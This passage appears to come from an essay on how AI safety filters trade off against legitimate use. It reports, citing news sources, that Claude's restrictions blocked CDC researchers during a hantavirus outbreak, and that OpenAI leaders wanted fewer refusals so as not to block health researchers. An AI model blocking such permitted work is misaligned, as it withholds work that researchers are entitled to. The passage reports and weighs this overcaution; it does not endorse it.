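Stronger protection can also block legitimate research. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A filter that flags 0.05% of all queries may flag a far larger share of a virologist's. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, also citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI executives told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often, so as not to block health researchers. If that account is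 right, some of the remaining weakness comes from a choice to limit refusals, as well as from the limits of training and filters.
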